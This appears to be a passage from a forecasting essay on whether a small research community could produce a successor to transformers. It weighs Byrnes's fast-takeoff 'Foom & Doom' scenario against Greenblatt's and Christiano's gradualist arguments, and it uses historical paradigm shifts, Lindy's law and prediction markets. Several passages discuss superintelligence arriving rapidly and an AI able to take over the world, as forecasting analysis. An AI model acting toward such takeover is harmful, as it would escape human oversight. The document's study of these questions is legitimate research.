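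The most important part of the argument is that a weak version of the successor would not be useful. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, so they pick up valuable skills early. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. If the system lacked something it needed for superintelligence, it would probably also be unable to use language or do serious intellectual work, so nearly all the effort would come before the system impressed anyone.

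The success of language models makes the wait longer, because a new method will attract little money or attention for doing what they already do. Byrnes thinks that shortly before the method succeeds, it will probably have about the same status as probabilistic programming, which beats a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and keen supporters, but is ignored by most researchers. He estimates that the method will take two years or less to go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence, and thinks this might happen in a single training run.

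### The case that weaker versions come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to build an inefficient version of the new method first, and probably to combine it with language models. Companies would run it on very large clusters because it would first become useful at that scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with far more chips will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

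Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core would mean quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but reaching their present level still took many years of research. He thinks developers could give a brain-like system far more human text to imitate than any person ever reads, and so make it useful sooner. Byrnes replied that this imitation would probably hinder the system. Nobody can test this yet because no such system exists.

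Board games offer some evidence for each side. In one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to better than the best in roughly 25 hours. But progress through the human range in chess and Go took many years over successive programs. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute.

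For AI systems that are about as good as top human experts, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate applied to the whole climb, it would take

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 40,000

times as much compute. A group that reached the skilled level with ten chips would need 400,000 of them to go the rest of the way in the same time. It could get by with fewer if it also improved the algorithm, which is what Byrnes expects, but it couldn't rely on simply training for longer.

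Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years, so this estimate doesn't directly apply to it. The longer period makes the scenario more plausible but also gives large companies much more time to notice.

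The dispute is older than language models. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual progress from the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have profited enormously by raising half as much to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world. So rivals would already be spending heavily on the same technology by the time the strongest version arrived.

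In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argued that something with 95% of the necessary technology needn't have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but no spacecraft, and that no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin had handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano answered that evolution had not been trying to produce useful technology when it produced chimpanzees, whereas AI developers will be. That is a reasonable answer, but it shows only that the chimpanzee example may not apply to AI, not that progress will be smooth.

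Christiano also argued that large improvements are easier to make in a technology on which people have spent little. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. This makes large, cheap improvements less likely for AI as a whole. But hardly anyone is spending money on brain-like learning, so by the same argument such improvements could still be possible there. Whether the argument supports Christiano or Byrnes depends on whether it should be applied to AI as a whole or to brain-like learning alone.

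### What happened to earlier weak versions

The disagreement is mostly about whether a weak version of the successor would be useful to anyone with money. Earlier changes of method provide at least a rough test of this.

| Case | What the weak version could do | Attention it attracted | Who developed it after the first clear win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in vision | Read zip codes and cheques | Too little to keep the field's support | Google hired AlexNet's authors within six months |
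| Deep networks in speech | Do well on a small benchmark in 2009 | Three large companies within three years | Those companies, with the Toronto group |
| Transformer | Compare two sentences but not write one, in 2016 | Little outside one group at Google | Google and OpenAI within about a year |
| Diffusion models | Produce worse pictures than GANs | A few small teams over five years | OpenAI, Google and Stability AI within about two years |
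| State-space models | Match small transformers on many tasks but copy text poorly | A great deal, almost at once | AI21 Labs and Nvidia within months, as parts of hybrids |

Byrnes is partly right about neglect. Diffusion models had few followers for five years, and the cheque-reading systems show that a weak version of an approach can be useful without attracting a large community. Challengers to language models may find it even harder to attract one, since language models already do so many things.

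But in every case where the method won, large organisations joined soon after the first clear win, while the method still had a lot of room to improve. AlexNet got 15.3% of ImageNet pictures wrong in 2012. By 2015 the best networks got less than 4% wrong, compared with an estimated human error rate of about 5%. Far more than 15 people worked on that improvement, and groups at Google, Oxford and Microsoft did much of the work.

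State-space models fit Greenblatt's prediction best, because companies combined them with attention before these models could replace it. AI21 Labs released Jamba, a hybrid of the two, only three months after the state-space model Mamba came out. If a brain-like method offered a similar partial benefit, such as learning from less data, companies would probably add it to their existing models too.

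These cases don't disprove Byrnes's argument, because they all involved methods that kept improving with more compute, which large companies had the most of. The method he describes would remove that advantage. But the cases make it unlikely that a small group could keep a visible success to itself for two years, especially if, as he expects, the researchers post their work online. To develop the successor alone, the group would have to finish within a few months or keep the important result secret.

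One reader of Byrnes's essay gave another reason to expect weak versions to be useful, which is that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain must have helped the first animals that had it. But an improvement that helps a rat find food might be useless to a software company. Engineers copying a finished brain could also find that nothing works until they add the last part, even though the brain evolved gradually.

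### Would laboratories wait until scaling stops?

In the May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects laboratories to stay with language models, and not risk a new design, for as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where it stopped.

This would leave small communities to find the successor and large laboratories to develop it. People outside the main effort are likely to write many of the shelved proposals, and a laboratory with huge data centres could then develop the one that worked. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat.

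A few months might well be enough for a first round of tests. With the compute for one leading training run, which normally lasts three months, a laboratory could test 100 proposals in the same time, each at a hundredth of the scale. But the winner might fall short at full size, as MiniMax's hybrid did, and a design whose advantage appears only at full size might come last in these tests. A new learning method might also need software and chips that nobody has built.

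Alexander's claim that laboratories won't take risks while scaling still works is too strong. Several companies have released hybrids while ordinary transformers were still improving. Google's researchers also developed the transformer when LSTMs still had room to improve, as an improved LSTM showed a year later. Companies do explore alternatives while existing designs are still improving, particularly when a new design is expected to save compute and can use their existing tools.

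They may be much more reluctant to try something that can't. If few people work on rival approaches until the dominant one falters, as in Kitcher's model, a laboratory that runs into trouble might find many modified transformers but hardly any well-developed alternatives to backpropagation. The small community's earlier work would then largely determine how long the confused period lasted.

### Lindy's law and the transformer's remaining life

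Alexander also offers a forecast of when the next large change will come. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. His post gives results without a formula, but they match the usual one. If something is a years old, its chance of lasting at least another t years is

a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so its chance of lasting another three is 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that a successor appears in that time is 25%. The same formula gives the odds of a change as large as modern deep learning.

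| What the next advance has to match | 25% chance it comes within | 50% chance it comes within | 25% chance it takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 9 years old | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 16 years old | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The usual justification is an argument that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized in 1993. Let a be the method's current age and T its total lifetime. If we are looking at the method at a random moment in its life, the share already over, a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The method lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which is the same as a/T being at most a/(a + t). Because a/T is evenly spread, the chance of that is a/(a + t).

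This is a sensible way to guess when only the transformer's age is known. It implies that the risk of replacement falls with time. The formula gives the transformer a 10% chance of being replaced in the next year, but if it survives to age 18, its chance of being replaced in the following year is only about 5%. The formula also makes very long lives likely enough that the average remaining life is infinite.

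But the present isn't a random moment in the transformer's life. People are making these forecasts because the transformer is extremely successful, and perhaps also because some of them think its best years are over. Lindy's law also leaves out everything they know besides the transformer's age, including how much money goes into it and how well its challengers perform. Even the age is debatable. Attention, the design's central component, dates from 2014, and counting from then would make the age 12 years and raise the median forecast from 9 years to 12.

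Assuming instead that the chance of replacement is the same every year gives a similar answer for the next few years but a very different one for the distant future. Four dominant methods in the report's earlier cases led for an average of about 8 years before a rival began to beat them (roughly 13 for phrase-based translation, 4 for LSTMs in language, 7 for GANs and 8 for convolutional networks in vision). At that rate, the chance that the transformer lasts another t years is e^(−t/8). This gives a 31% chance of a successor within three years and 68% within nine, but only a 3% chance that none comes for 27.

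That calculation has its own bias, because it includes only methods that lost their lead. Including backpropagation, which has dominated neural network training since the late 1980s, would raise the average a lot. Some of the replacements were also smaller advances than the transformer. The most reliable conclusion is that a 25% to 30% chance within three years isn't absurd, while the estimate for 27 years depends almost entirely on which assumption one chooses.

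Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the likely wait because he expects a growing workforce and AI systems to shorten it. If the work is getting harder faster than useful effort is growing, the wait could be longer. The forecast is the same whether three people at a university or 300 at OpenAI make the discovery, so it supports neither side on community size.

### What other people expect

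Byrnes's forecast for his new method is "probably 5 to 25 years" from June 2025, though he stresses that nobody knows. Lindy's law implies a lower chance, just under 40%, that the next advance falls 5 to 25 years from now, whether that advance has to match the transformer or deep learning.

Byrnes has since adjusted how he describes the limits of language models. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he said he should never have predicted that they would "plateau", because they could keep improving at some things without ever matching people at others. He also conceded that, if forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated them. He still expects another paradigm. But every improvement in language models raises the level a new method has to reach before anyone pays attention, which could lengthen the period when only a small community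 works on that method.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he would bet on another new architecture bringing "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling won't be enough, quotes the remark with several cuts in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He adds in brackets that Altman meant people should look for the architecture with AI's help, and takes the remark as a sign that industry leaders are losing faith in scaling.

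Altman said less than that in the quotation. He can believe that a better architecture exists and still expect large gains from the current one. He didn't claim to have found the new design, and the quotation includes no prediction about who will. If AI does much of the searching, though, companies with the best models and the most chips would have an advantage over small groups. Byrnes disagrees on this point and expects language models to help about as much as earlier research tools such as PyTorch.

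Researchers as a whole seem sceptical that scaling will be enough. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The 475 respondents were mostly academics and weren't a random sample of the field. Academics who can't afford large training runs may be more inclined to believe that something else will matter more.

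The survey is also old by AI standards, and its questions were about AGI, not architectures. A respondent who thinks scaling won't produce AGI might expect a new training method for transformers, a return to symbolic reasoning, or no AGI at all. The survey therefore shows that many researchers see room for new ideas, but not how many expect a successor to the transformer, let alone one from a small community.

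A public bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush is much more specific. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if transformer-like models still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins if they don't.

Forecasters have favoured Frankle, but by very different margins. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters gave the transformer a 98% chance in October 2025, up from 72% among 13 forecasters a year earlier. Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave it only 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One trader stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures in favour of reinforcement learning.

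Some of the gap may come from uncertainty about the bet's wording. Another Manifold user asked how hybrids such as Jamba would count. With less than three months left, Frankle will very probably win if hybrids count as transformer-like. If they don't, the outcome could depend on the leading closed models, whose developers haven't published their full designs.
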